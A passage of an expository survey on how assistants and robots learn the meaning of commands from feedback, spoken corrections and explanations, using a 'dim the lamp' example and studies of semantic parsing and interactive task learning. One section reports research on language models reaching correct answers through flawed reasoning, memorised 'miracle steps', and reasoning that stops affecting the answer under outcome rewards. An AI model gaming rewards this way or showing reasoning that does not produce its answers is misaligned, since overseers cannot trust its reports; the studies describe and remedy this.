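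That model was far too weak for the problems, and a vote works better when the model is usually right. The share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for treating wrong majorities as a fixed flaw, when the labels can get worse during training. One of those remedies uses an outside tool to check the answers and gives the verified ones more weight in the vote.

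A home assistant would create the same loop if it stored every action the user didn't complain about as a correct example of the command. Its confidence would then grow as much from repeating its own actions as from learning what the user wants.

### When a Bayesian learner recovers

A Bayesian learner can abandon an entrenched meaning much faster. Suppose it assigns odds of 99 to 1 to "desk lamp" over "nearest lamp", and the user scolds it for lowering the desk lamp while sitting on the sofa. If the user is again 90% reliable, the scolding is nine times as likely under "nearest lamp". The odds fall to 11 to 1 after this scolding and to about 1.2 to 1 after a second. A third puts "nearest lamp" ahead by about 7 to 1.

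A gradient learner that counts the complaint as a reward of −1 changes each score by only 0.01, which moves the odds from 99:1 to about 97:1. The two learners differ because the Bayesian learner checks every candidate meaning against each response, including meanings it did not act on, while the gradient learner adjusts the policy around the meaning it picked. When the policy is almost certain of that meaning, the adjustment is tiny.

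A Bayesian learner still needs to see a situation that distinguishes the true meaning from the wrong one, and it must give the true meaning some probability at the start. If that initial probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, because the learner updates by multiplying it by a likelihood.

The harder case is when the true meaning is missing from the assistant's list. Suppose that "dim" means "lower whichever lamp is glaring on my screen", but the assistant considers only "desk lamp" and "nearest lamp", at even odds. Over 20 evenings on the sofa, where the floor lamp is nearest, the desk lamp is the one glaring 12 times and the floor lamp 8 times. Each evening multiplies the odds by nine in favour of whichever meaning fits, so the assistant ends up favouring "desk lamp" at odds of 6,561 to 1. Yet "desk lamp" has failed on 8 of the 20 evenings, when the assistant's model of the user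 predicts about two failures.

As in the self-calibrating system of Grizou and colleagues, the odds only compare the candidates with one another. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes this point about robots that learn from people who guide or push their arms. Tracking uncertainty does not protect such a robot, because it only compares the hypotheses and does not test whether any of them is correct. The paper proposes estimating how well the hypotheses explain the person's input and learning less from input that they explain badly. In the lamp example, eight failures where the model predicted two would be a reason to stop updating and look for a new meaning. The numbered stacks in SHRDLURN were another case of a missing meaning.

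### Searching more widely and sharing the credit

Guu and colleagues tested one remedy for biased exploration and another for biased credit. Their system uses beam search, which builds many programs piece by piece and keeps only the best unfinished ones at each step. Even if one program has nearly all the probability, a beam with 32 places still holds 31 others. But the correct program can drop out early if its first pieces score poorly. Randomised beam search therefore has a probability ε of filling each place with a random candidate instead of the best remaining one.

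The remedy for biased credit is an equalising update, which its inventors call "meritocratic". Let q(z) be a program's share of the total probability of all the programs that earned the reward. The update replaces that share with

q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ q(z′)^β

where the sum runs over the same programs. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, β = 1 gives the correct one about 1% of the credit, β = 0.5 gives it 9% and β = 0 gives it half.

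Guu and colleagues tested both on three sets of tasks. Alchemy has commands that leave words out, such as "throw the rest out". Tangrams has commands that refer to earlier actions, such as "repeat step 3". Scene has commands that refer to people by their clothes or position, or as "he". The table gives the percentage of tests in which the scene was correct after five commands. The randomised searches used ε = 0.15.

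| Search and update | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam, 32 places | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary beam, 128 places | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomised beam, 32 places | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| The same, with equal credit (β = 0) | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Randomising the search helped in every domain, and helped more than making the beam four times larger. Equal credit helped a lot in Scene, made little difference in Alchemy and hurt in Tangrams, where programs can refer to objects only by position. It did speed up learning in Alchemy, where the full system reached 60% accuracy on validation tests in half the time. Guu and colleagues suggest that equal credit is most useful early, when the policy is unreliable, and that β should perhaps rise towards 1 as the policy improves.

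In the "dim" example, either meaning would have earned the praise at the desk, so equal credit gives each half. When the assistant is 99% sure of "desk lamp", this pushes the score of "nearest lamp" up by 0.49, nearly 500 times as much as the exact gradient did. The drawback is that an assistant that had correctly learned "nearest lamp" would get the same push back towards even odds every evening at the desk.

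Sharing credit also requires knowing which other meanings would have succeeded. Guu and colleagues gave their system the correct final scene, so it could check any program it found. An assistant likewise learns the correct result for the current situation when it is praised, but a complaint shows only that its action was wrong.

Learning can still work when 1,600 programs share credit equally, even though each gets less than a tenth of a percent, because the correct programs agree across examples. Many commands mention a yellow hat, for instance. The phrase has the same meaning in all the correct programs, while the spurious ones connect it with a red shirt in one scene and with position 3 in another, so their effects tend to cancel out. If a user gives every command from the same chair, the examples lack this variety and the wrong meanings may not cancel out.

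The full system got 46.2% of the Scene tests right, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary method and 33.9% for REINFORCE. The ordinary method had learned to refer to people only by their position in the row, which resembles the computer's reading of "pos". In Tangrams, REINFORCE did as well as the full system.

### Hints from the words

*Policy Shaping and Generalized Update Equations for Semantic Parsing from Denotations* (Misra, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers questions about tables, such as which nation scored the most points. A program that looks up the nation of one particular player may give the right answer, but it has nothing to do with "most" or "points". Random exploration does not favour the correct program over the many spurious ones like this, so the researchers used simple clues from the question's wording to steer the search.

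Policy shaping multiplies the search policy by a separate judgement of each program:

shaped(y | x) ∝ search(y | x) · exp(η · critique(y, x))

Here x is the question, y is a program and η sets how much to trust the judgement. The critique score rises with the share of the program's words that also occur in the question. It rises further for any of 40 pairs that Misra and colleagues listed by hand, such as "most" in the question and Max in the program.

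They then examined the system's top-ranked program for each of 100 training questions. Without shaping, 53 of these programs were spurious, compared with 23 with shaping. Shaping also raised their best learner's accuracy on new questions from 43.7% to 49.7%. But when they made the clues a permanent part of the model, accuracy on development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%. They suspect that such strong assumptions keep the model from generalising, so the clues seem more useful for guiding the search for programs than as a fixed part of the model.

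In this experiment, however, the system answered only 31.3% of new questions correctly with equal credit (β = 0), compared with 41.6% when the most probable rewarded program got all the credit. Policy shaping raised the second figure to 45.2% but lowered the first slightly, to 30.1%. Misra and colleagues conclude that a learner can make bolder updates when its search finds better programs. Equal credit therefore limits the harm from a poor search, but it lowers accuracy once the search has good clues.

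The word "dim" itself would help the assistant only a little. It suggests making a lamp less bright, but not whether the user means the same lamp every time or whichever is nearest.

### Situations that separate rival meanings

Changing how the learner updates cannot help when every rival meaning has always succeeded. The learner needs a new situation in which those meanings give different results. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, created such situations for questions about tables. One question asked where an athlete's last first-place finish had taken place, and the answer in the table was Thailand. A spurious program that looked for the first-place finish with the longest time also returned Thailand. After they shuffled the table's contents, the correct program returned China and the spurious one returned Germany.

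Their method has four steps:

1. Find all the programs, up to a certain size, that give the right answer on the original table. There were about 25,000 per question on average.
2. Generate 30 altered tables and group the programs that give the same answers on all of them.
3. Choose the five altered tables that should reveal the most about which group is correct.
4. Ask people to answer the question for those five tables, and discard the groups that disagree.

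The third step minimises the uncertainty that should remain after the answers come in:

remaining uncertainty = (1/N) · Σ n · log₂ n

N is the number of groups, and n is the number of groups that would give a particular set of answers. With eight groups, the uncertainty stays at 3 bits if they all answer alike. It falls to about 2.5 bits if a table separates one group from the other seven, to 2 bits if a table splits them four against four, and to zero if all eight give different answers.

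With correct answers for the altered tables, five well-chosen tables ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs and left a single group in 32.7% of cases, compared with 22.6% for five random tables. Answers from online workers were less reliable. They eliminated the correct group in 9% of cases and every program in 11.3%, and in the remaining cases they ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs. Keeping programs that disagreed with only one answer reduced the cases in which no program survived to 3%, but also reduced the share of spurious programs removed to 78%. With a Bayesian update, one mistaken answer would lower a meaning's probability without eliminating it.

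An assistant can calculate where its candidate meanings for a command differ, even though it can't rearrange the furniture. For "dim", it could give special attention to feedback from the sofa, or describe an evening there and ask the user what should happen. It could also keep its confidence from rising while all the evidence comes from the desk.

### Right answers for wrong reasons in language models

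The same problem has become prominent in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks only the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The method is a spurious meaning of "simplify", but it gives the right answer for 16/64, so a check of the answer alone would not catch it.

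Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model as judge and found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of three models' correct answers. When they then trained one model, its accuracy rose, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at about 30%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic. They studied GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β, the expected advantage of sound reasoning is

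(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

where p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so with enough attempts per problem, training favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues also found that the share of attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from early in training.

The two findings are compatible. Reward strengthens correct answers whether the reasoning behind them is sound or flawed. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, then correct answers with sound reasoning rise from 14% to 42% of attempts, and those with flawed reasoning from 6% to 18%.

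The theorem also applies to "dim", with α = 1 and β = 0.9. At 99% belief in the wrong meaning, dividing by σ makes the average push about three times as large, but the push is still tiny, and it disappears if β equals α. The theorem also assumes a large group of attempts. With 16 attempts per group and a 1% chance of the right meaning on each, 85% of groups would not contain the right meaning.

Studies of GRPO have found this bias in practice. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after training, and found that GRPO mostly made likely solutions likelier and rarely raised the probability of the rarest ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains the bias as Guu and colleagues did: likely solutions get larger expected updates, and a correct solution that never appears among the attempts loses probability to those that do.

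Rewarding only the final answer may also encourage models to guess an answer and verify it rather than derive it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes this as a conjecture that still needs a controlled training experiment.

Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer seems to help. Ding and colleagues trained a smaller judge to spot flawed reasoning and cut the reward for correct answers that relied on it. In an earlier trial with a harsher penalty, progress was slower at first, because flawed solutions had initially helped the model to reach correct answers at all, but the final results were better. Mang and colleagues scored each solution against criteria written for that problem. This cut "miracle steps", in which the correct result appears without a valid derivation, by 71%. Many of these steps probably came from memory. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct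 answer was among its 64 most probable guesses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws.

A judge can assess only the reasoning it sees, which may not be what produced the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. They trained on 40 kinds of task, and in 19 of them the reasoning came to matter less for the answer during training, although accuracy generally improved. In 18, cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference by the end. This was reversed, without lowering accuracy, when they added a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and that another model can use to work out the answer.

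An assistant that learns commands has an advantage over these models if it stores meanings as explicit goals or programs, because the stored meaning actually determines what the assistant does, and the assistant can show that meaning to the user. The user could then respond to the interpretation itself, for example by saying "no, I mean whichever lamp is nearest me". This would be the counterpart of rewarding a model for good reasoning.

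## Learning from spoken corrections in interactive task learning

To follow the correction "No, the floor lamp," an assistant must know which lamp is the floor lamp. A new assistant may not know, so it has to learn the phrase from the same correction it is trying to understand. The self-calibrating system of Grizou and colleagues similarly had to learn a task and the user's signals together. The timing of the correction helps, because the user is objecting to the action the assistant has just taken.

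Mattias Appelgren and Alex Lascarides of the University of Edinburgh built a series of learners on this observation. Their 2019 paper, *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, introduced the task that most of the series uses. Their 2020 paper, *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, extended it and reported the larger experiments.

### A tower with unknown rules

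A simulated agent has ten coloured blocks on a table and knows that it must stack them all into towers. It does not know that the finished towers must also obey certain rules, and it has no colour words. It sees each block's colour only as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. A simulated teacher watches and objects as soon as the agent makes a move that it will have to undo.

The idea comes from workplaces with long manuals of rules. Amazon, for example, requires the label on a package containing batteries to be on the left. Nobody could list every rule for a new packer in advance, but a supervisor can easily object when the packer breaks one.

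Suppose the teacher says "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks". The sentence has two candidate meanings:

- Every red block must sit on a blue block, though a blue block may carry anything.
- Every blue block must carry a red block, though a red block may sit on anything.

A speaker could separate the two by stressing one of the colours, but speech recognisers of the time did not pick up stress reliably, so the agent has to work without it. Instead, the teacher points at the tower if the two top blocks break the rule, and at a loose block if the move has left nowhere to put that block.

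### What the correction implies about the blocks

In conversation, people expect each remark to connect to something that came before it. Linguists call this discourse coherence, and they distinguish several kinds of connection, including correction. If the speaker is sincere and well informed, a correction is true and contradicts some part of what it corrects. In the tower task, this means that at least one of the two rules is in force and that the last move broke it. Placing a yellow block on a green one could not have prompted the remark.

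Only four situations fit.

| Teacher points at | Top block | Block under it | Loose block | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower | Red | Not blue | – | Every red block sits on a blue one |
| The tower | Not red | Blue | – | Every blue block carries a red one |
| A loose block | Not red | Blue | Red | Every red block sits on a blue one |
| A loose block | Red | Not blue | Blue | Every blue block carries a red one |

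In the third row, the agent has covered a blue block that was needed for a red one, and the table now has more red blocks than blue blocks to put them on.

An agent that either recognises the colours or knows the rule can work out the other from the table. If it can do neither, it asks a question such as "is the block I just placed red?", and either answer leaves only one possible row.

### One correction, three updates

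Usually the agent knows a little of each, and it weighs the rows by probability. In the 2020 version, every rule starts with a probability of 0.1 of being in force, and any block has a probability of 0.5 of matching a colour word the agent has just met. Suppose the agent has learned enough about "red" to give the top block a probability of 0.9 of being red, but has never heard "blue". The teacher points at the tower, so only the first two rows are possible:

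- top block red, lower block not blue, first rule in force: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045
- top block not red, lower block blue, second rule in force: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005

Rescaled, the two readings have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent uses them in three ways.

1. The first rule rises from 0.1 to 0.91, which is the 0.9 from the first reading plus a tenth of the 0.1 from the second, since both rules could be in force at once. The agent adds any rule above 0.5 to its goal.
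2. The top block becomes an example of "red", with a weight of 0.9. The agent will judge later blocks by how close their colour is to its stored examples. It has also learned that the lower block is probably not blue, although the colour model in this version trained only on positive examples.
3. A planning program receives the new goal and the likeliest colours, and looks for a sequence of moves. The colours may make the goal impossible, for instance if the agent thinks there are more red blocks than blue ones. It then revises its colour judgements, trying the more probable revisions first, until a plan exists or it gives up and ignores the rules.

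If "red" had also been new, the two readings would have been equally probable. The agent asks its question whenever no rule has a probability above 0.7.

Corrections also teach words differently than instructions do. "Put a red block on a blue block" implies that the scene contains a block of each colour. After "no, pick up only blue blocks", the agent can treat the block it is holding as a negative example of "blue". In the study, the assistant learns from "no, the floor lamp" that the lamp it has just lowered is not the floor lamp. Since the room has only two lamps, the phrase must refer to the other one.

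### What the words add to "no"

Appelgren and Lascarides measured the value of the words by comparing the agent with one that learned only from "no" and the pointing. That second agent could infer that blocks coloured like the top one must not go on blocks coloured like the one below. When the teacher pointed at a loose block, the agent tried to break one of the two possible rules to see whether the teacher would object. A third agent carried nothing over from one building problem to the next and only avoided repeating a corrected move within a problem.

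Each agent faced 50 building problems under the same rules, and the experimenters repeated this for 50 sets of rules. The table gives the average number of mistakes over the 50 problems.

| Rules in force | No learning | Hears only "no" | Uses the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour-on-colour rule and one limit on a colour | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two colour-on-colour rules | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
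| Three colour-on-colour rules | 288 | 126 | 38 |

With two rules, the agent that used the words of the corrections averaged about 0.5 mistakes per problem, while the agent that heard only "no" averaged two. The advantage is large, but these figures slightly overstate it because the first agent could ask about colours when stuck, and questions did not count as mistakes.

The words in a correction help most when they recur. In the 2019 experiments, the agent that used these words learned three rules much faster when all of them mentioned red than when each used different colours. With different colours, it performed much more like the agent that heard only "no". On a problem with a single rule, the agent that used words learned that rule in a form a person could read, while the other agent learned 25 rules about colour categories with names like C15.

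References to earlier corrections can also help. "No, that is wrong for the same reason" means that two mistakes broke the same rule, so the agent can use evidence about either mistake to interpret both. These references helped when both readings of "red blocks should be on blue blocks" applied, because the agent tended to assume that only one did. Its average number of mistakes fell from 17.7 to 11.8. The benefit was less consistent with other sets of rules.

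The agent can also learn from silence, since this teacher always objects to a bad move. If the agent is fairly sure that every blue block must carry a red one, and the teacher says nothing when it puts a block on a blue one, the new block is probably red. As with trainers whose habits the learner knows, this inference works only if the silence is deliberate. Learning from silence reduced mistakes from 38.3 to 35.5 with three rules, and from 17.7 to 12.8 when both readings applied.

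The agent lacks the memory to draw every conclusion that a correction supports. The correction "You can only have one red block in any tower" implies that some block lower down is already red. Working out which block reduced mistakes from 11.7 to 7.7 in the hardest test of such rules. But for some corrections that combine two rules, the agent would also have had to consider the colour of every block on the table. There were about a million combinations, and the program ran out of memory.

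### A teacher who misses mistakes or corrects them late

Real teachers don't always pay attention. Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, gave the agent a teacher who sometimes says nothing after a mistake and sometimes says "no" after a correct move, perhaps because they have just noticed an earlier mistake. The agent therefore can't assume that silence means approval or that "no" refers to its last action.

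The original agent reasons with a network of linked facts. It sees the blocks' colour numbers and uses them as evidence of whether each block is red or blue, which it cannot see directly. The colours determine which candidate rules the last move broke. The move deserves a correction if it broke a rule that is in force. A perfect teacher speaks exactly when a correction is due, so the agent can tell whether the move deserved one by whether the teacher speaks.

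The 2021 version splits that fact into whether the teacher spoke, which is visible, and whether the last move deserved correction, which is hidden. It connects the two with two error rates, which measure how often the teacher misses a mistake and how often the teacher objects to a correct move.

Take rates of 10% and 5%, and suppose the agent gives its last move a probability of 0.3 of having broken a rule.

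| What the teacher does | Probability of a mistake, perfect teacher | Probability of a mistake, imperfect teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0.04 |
| Corrects the move | 1 | 0.89 |

The calculation for silence is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 against 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. If the teacher missed half of all mistakes, silence would leave a 0.18 probability that the agent had made a mistake, so the agent would learn only a little from it.

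Accounting for these small doubts takes a lot of computation. With a perfect teacher, the agent can drop most combinations of colours and rules because their probability is exactly zero. Far fewer have zero probability when the teacher is imperfect, so the new agent keeps only a fixed number of the most probable combinations after each step.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with the 2020 one, which trusts the teacher completely. In one experiment, the teacher missed between 10% and 100% of the mistakes whose only effect was to leave a loose block with nowhere to go, but every correction it did give was right. People seem likely to miss these mistakes too, because spotting them requires thinking several moves ahead. The two agents performed equally well. Both made more mistakes than with a perfect teacher but seemed to learn the task just as thoroughly in the end.

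Errors about the visible tower were more harmful. The teacher both missed mistakes and objected to correct moves, at rates of 10% or 25%. The trusting agent sometimes failed to learn the task at all and acted almost at random. The agent that allowed for errors also did worse than with a perfect teacher, but its results stayed within a much narrower range.

The experimenters gave the agent the teacher's true error rates, which no household assistant would have. The agent also only partly handles late corrections. Suppose an assistant dims the wrong lamp and then turns on the radio before the user says "no, the floor lamp". An agent of this kind could conclude that the remark probably doesn't concern the radio, but the model has no step for tracing the remark back to the lamp, so the agent would discount a valid correction instead of learning from it.

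### "No, do it gently"

An assistant can choose the right action but perform it in the wrong way. Someone wiping marker off a table has to press hard and move fast, but doing the same to spilled almonds would scatter them. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023), the agent must learn which manner suits which situation, along with what words like "gently" mean. Appelgren and Lascarides point out that when a user gives the correction "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly", the agent may not have recognised the almonds, may not have known the rule, or may have believed that it was already being gentle.

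The experiments replaced wiping with an abstract task. The agent saw a coloured shape and chose the speed, energy and direction of a movement. A full correction named the situation, as in "no, when you see red squares do it gently and slowly". A partial one, such as "no, do it quickly", left the agent to work out which features of the situation meant it should move quickly.

Suppose the agent hears "no, do it quickly" in front of a red square. This supports a rule about red squares, all red things or all squares. Later the agent handles a red heart slowly and the teacher says "yes", which counts against a rule for all red things. If the teacher also says "yes" when the agent handles a blue square slowly, a rule for red squares is the best remaining explanation.

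The agent learns the word itself from both answers. When the user says "No, gently", the agent treats the movement it has just made as an example of one that is not gentle. When the user says "Yes", the agent treats the movement as an example of a gentle one, but only if it is fairly sure that the situation called for gentleness. It therefore learns more from a "yes" after it has had some corrections.

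The table gives average mistakes over 100 situations.

| Agent | Full corrections only | Half the rules corrected partially |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Ignores examples of what a manner is not | 10 | 22 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Uses everything | 5 | 11 |

Even the random agent made about twice as many mistakes in the second experiment, so the two columns do not show that partial corrections double the number of mistakes. Comparisons within a column are safer, and in those the wording of corrections clearly helped. But each experiment had only five sets of rules, and the results varied a lot between them. Appelgren and Lascarides were also unsure why the agent did so badly without its negative examples.

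### A robot that lacks the concept

In the tower task, the teacher reveals the rules one correction at a time. A user's initial command may also contain a word the assistant doesn't know. In *SECURE*, Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that hears "put the two granny smith apples inside the basket" without having any concept of a granny smith. Its object detector could find the apples but not tell the varieties apart.

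The robot can ask the user to show it examples before it starts. Once it starts, the user corrects its mistakes, and what a correction implies depends on what the robot has just done.

| The robot has just | The user points and says | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up an apple | "No. This is a golden delicious" | The apple is a golden delicious and not a granny smith |
| Put a cube in front of a ball, when told to put it in front of a cylinder | "No. This is a sphere" | The ball is a sphere and not a cylinder |
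| Said that it has finished | "No. This is a granny smith" | The robot has overlooked a granny smith |

Small words such as "the two" also carry information. If the user responds to "show me the two granny smiths" by pointing at two apples, then no other object on the table is a granny smith. "Show me a granny smith" would have produced only one positive example.

Rubavicius and colleagues tested three versions of the robot on four arrangements of apples, in every possible order. The first drew all these conclusions. The second could ask questions and learn from corrections, but ignored what "the two" implies about the remaining apples. The third could only try the task and wait for corrections. The robot earned a point for success and lost points for questions and failures.

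| Robot | Points after four tasks | Cost of questions and failures | Score for recognising granny smiths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 | 7.70 | 50.5% |
| Questions, without the extra conclusions | −3.45 | 7.45 | 45.1% |
| Questions, with the extra conclusions | 0.47 | 3.63 | 51.6% |

The full version took much less effort to teach, but it was not statistically significantly better at recognising the apples. Most of its gain on the real robot came from asking good questions before it touched anything. In longer simulations with blocks, drawing the extra conclusions also improved recognition, by about 5% over the version that ignored them and 10% over the one that only received corrections.

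### Correcting a robot that is sure of itself

A robot that is confident in a false belief won't ask the questions that could reveal its mistake. *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, examines how a correction can remove such a belief.

Suppose a robot has to move a cube but picks up a red cylinder, which it has misclassified as the cube. The user says "No, this is a cylinder". If the robot treats this as a plain statement, it learns only that the object is a cylinder. It has no general rule that an object can have only one label, and such a rule would be unsafe because an apple can also be a granny smith. The robot may therefore conclude that the object is both a cube and a cylinder, and continue with its plan.

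If the robot treats the remark as a correction, it also has to infer why picking up the object was a mistake. The instruction was to move a cube, so the object cannot be one. If the robot had given the object a 0.9 probability of being a cube, that drops to zero. The robot also stores the object as an example of what a cube does not look like, which helps it identify cubes on the next table of blocks.

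The robot needs only one such correction because it assumes the user is always right, whereas the Bayesian assistant needed several scoldings to give up an entrenched meaning of "dim". The robot would therefore accept a wrong correction as fact, while a Bayesian learner that allows for mistakes can recover from one.

Rubavičius also started simulated robots with biased beliefs, giving each of three textures a 70% probability of applying to any given object before any teaching. The robot that drew the extra conclusions from the user's words recognised objects about as well as it had without the bias. A simpler version, which could ask questions but ignored what the user's answers implied about other objects, did clearly worse than it had without the bias. With the opposite bias, a starting probability of 30%, the extra conclusions made little difference to the points the robots earned, because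 most of these conclusions are that an object lacks a property, which the robot's starting beliefs already made likely. These biases are mild, however, since a starting belief of 70% is far from the 99% of an entrenched meaning.

### Obeying a correction and learning from it

A robot can carry out a correction without learning from it. If an assistant hears "no, the floor lamp" and dims the floor lamp but keeps its old meaning of "dim", it will make the same mistake next time. OLAF, a system for teaching robots through spoken corrections, updates the robot's policy so that the robot doesn't repeat the mistake. The Edinburgh agents store what they learn as rules, word examples or both, which has a similar effect.

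Their main weakness is how little they can understand. In the tower and manner experiments, the teacher was a program that used a handful of sentence patterns. A general English grammar picked out the colour words in the tower task, but Appelgren and Lascarides hand-wrote the list of rules each pattern could express. The agent and teacher also shared exact rules for when the teacher would speak. The tower world had ten blocks, all in plain view, and the agent could undo every move. SECURE used a language model to interpret phrases in its simulations, and a person taught the real robot. But its designers still had to specify what a correction means after each kind of action, so adding an action such as moving around the room would require further work.

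Language models remove much of the need for fixed sentence patterns. In *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs*, Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models turn freely worded instructions into actions for a virtual household robot. Four Toshiba researchers typed 484 instructions, 127 of them while the robot still had steps left. Some were corrections that only make sense once the user has seen what the robot is doing.

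In one exchange, the user asked the robot to move an egg to the counter. The robot had picked up the egg and reached the counter when the user typed "actually take it to the pot". The language model correctly interpreted "it" as the egg, but its new plan did not account for the robot's current state and began by picking up the egg, which the robot was already holding.

Overall, gpt-5-mini produced exactly the right plan for 67% of the instructions and the open model Qwen3 for 59%. Both had trouble with instructions that arrived during a task. The test was strict, since choosing a different potato from the one in the reference plan counted as an error. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

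Stoyanchev and colleagues used corrections without retraining either model. When the system misread an instruction during data collection, the user typed the right plan, and the system saved it with the instruction and the state of the room. A model could then use saved cases to interpret new instructions. Five cases chosen for their similarity to the current situation helped more than forty chosen at random. A home assistant could save its corrections the same way and, when the user next said "dim" from the sofa, look up what happened the last time it lowered the desk lamp.

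## Teaching new commands by explanation, description and questions

A user can give a spoken correction only after the assistant has done something. If a user tells a robot to "discard the soda" and the robot has never heard the verb "discard", it has no action to try, so the user first has to explain what the command means.

### How Rosie learns "discard"

Rosie, the robotic agent from Laird's group, runs on Soar, a software framework for agents that reason with if-then rules and keep separate memories for facts, rules and past events. It starts with a few built-in actions, such as picking things up and driving to a place. Mininger's *Expanding Task Diversity in Explanation-Based Interactive Task Learning* follows Rosie through a single command. Rosie tries to carry it out and stops wherever it lacks the knowledge to continue.

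| What Rosie lacks | How it finds out | Rule it stores |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Asks "What is the goal?" | To discard x, get x into the garbage |
| The next step | Plans, or asks "What should I do next?" | If x is visible and not in the gripper, consider picking it up |
| When to take each step | Replays the task in simulation | If x is in the gripper and the garbage is near, put x in the garbage |
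| When the task is possible | Replays the task in simulation | If x is visible and there is a garbage bin, discarding x is an option |

Here the teacher answers, "The goal is that the soda is in the garbage," and tells Rosie to pick up the soda. The teacher may not need to say more, because Rosie can often plan the last two steps itself.

Rosie learns the last two rules in the table from a single success. It recalls the situation it started in, simulates its own steps in order, and notes which facts each step depended on. The rules leave out facts that played no part in reaching the goal, such as the can's colour, so one lesson can be enough.

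The method needs a good model of what each action does. In an early version, Rosie learned nothing about how to perform a task if its simulation failed to reach the goal. Driving is a common cause of failure, because Rosie can't predict what it will see from a new position. Mininger later had Rosie store the taught sequence of steps too, so it could learn a task even when it couldn't explain why the steps worked.

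### When the rule is too general or too narrow

Rosie generalises commands by a rule of thumb. Anything that appears in both the command and the goal becomes a blank, and anything that appears only in the goal stays fixed. In "discard the soda", the soda becomes a blank and the garbage stays fixed, so "discard the newspaper" works without another lesson.

In a home with a recycling bin, this rule is too general about objects, because it covers the newspaper, and too narrow about places, because the goal is always the garbage. Rosie asks for help only when it lacks knowledge, and it already has a rule that covers the newspaper, so the teacher gets no warning until the robot drives to the wrong bin. Mininger assumes an expert teacher and leaves recovery from teaching errors for others to study.

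The same rule of thumb would cause trouble with "dim". Suppose the user at the desk answers Rosie's question with "the goal is that the desk lamp is darker". Because the command named no lamp, Rosie keeps the desk lamp fixed and learns the spurious meaning from a single explanation. If the command had been "Dim the desk lamp", Rosie would have treated the lamp as a variable. The answer "the goal is that the lamp nearest me is darker" would have been better still, provided Rosie could represent "nearest me", because Rosie stores the fixed parts of a goal as descriptions and matches them to the room each time.

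### A phone assistant that stores the steps

LIA, the Learning from Instruction Agent, runs on Android phones and also asks the user to teach it when it can't interpret a command. *Conversational Learning* (Arabshahi, Mazaitis and colleagues) gives the example of a user who wants LIA to tell their spouse about any new Saturday meeting. The user breaks this into steps LIA can already perform: check the weekday, create a text message, fill in the number and the text, and send it. LIA links these steps to the new phrase and tries to apply them to similar commands. In a sample conversation, the user teaches it to tell a project team about a meeting at 4 pm, then asks it to tell an assistant "I will be busy at 4", a command with a different recipient and message.

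LIA stores a sequence, whereas Rosie stores a goal where it can and plans towards it. A sequence is a reasonable choice on a phone. Laird and colleagues point out that software assistants face little uncertainty about what they perceive or what their actions will do, so they can learn a lot from one example. LIA also keeps training its parser on the interpretations that users accept. This adapts the parser to a user's phrasing, but an accepted interpretation can still be spurious.

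Both systems began with restricted English. While learning tic-tac-toe, one version of Rosie asked its teacher, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?"

### VAL: a language model that only parses

Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, wanted to keep the stored tasks of such systems and let people talk normally. Their Verbal Apprentice Learner handles a message in five steps:

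1. It splits the message into actions in order of time and replaces words like "it" with what they refer to.
2. It matches each action to one it knows and chooses the objects involved.
3. It turns the match back into a sentence and checks that this paraphrases what the user said.
4. If nothing matches, it asks "How do I do that?" and treats the answer in the same way, until every step rests on built-in actions.
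5. It names the new task and decides which objects become blanks.

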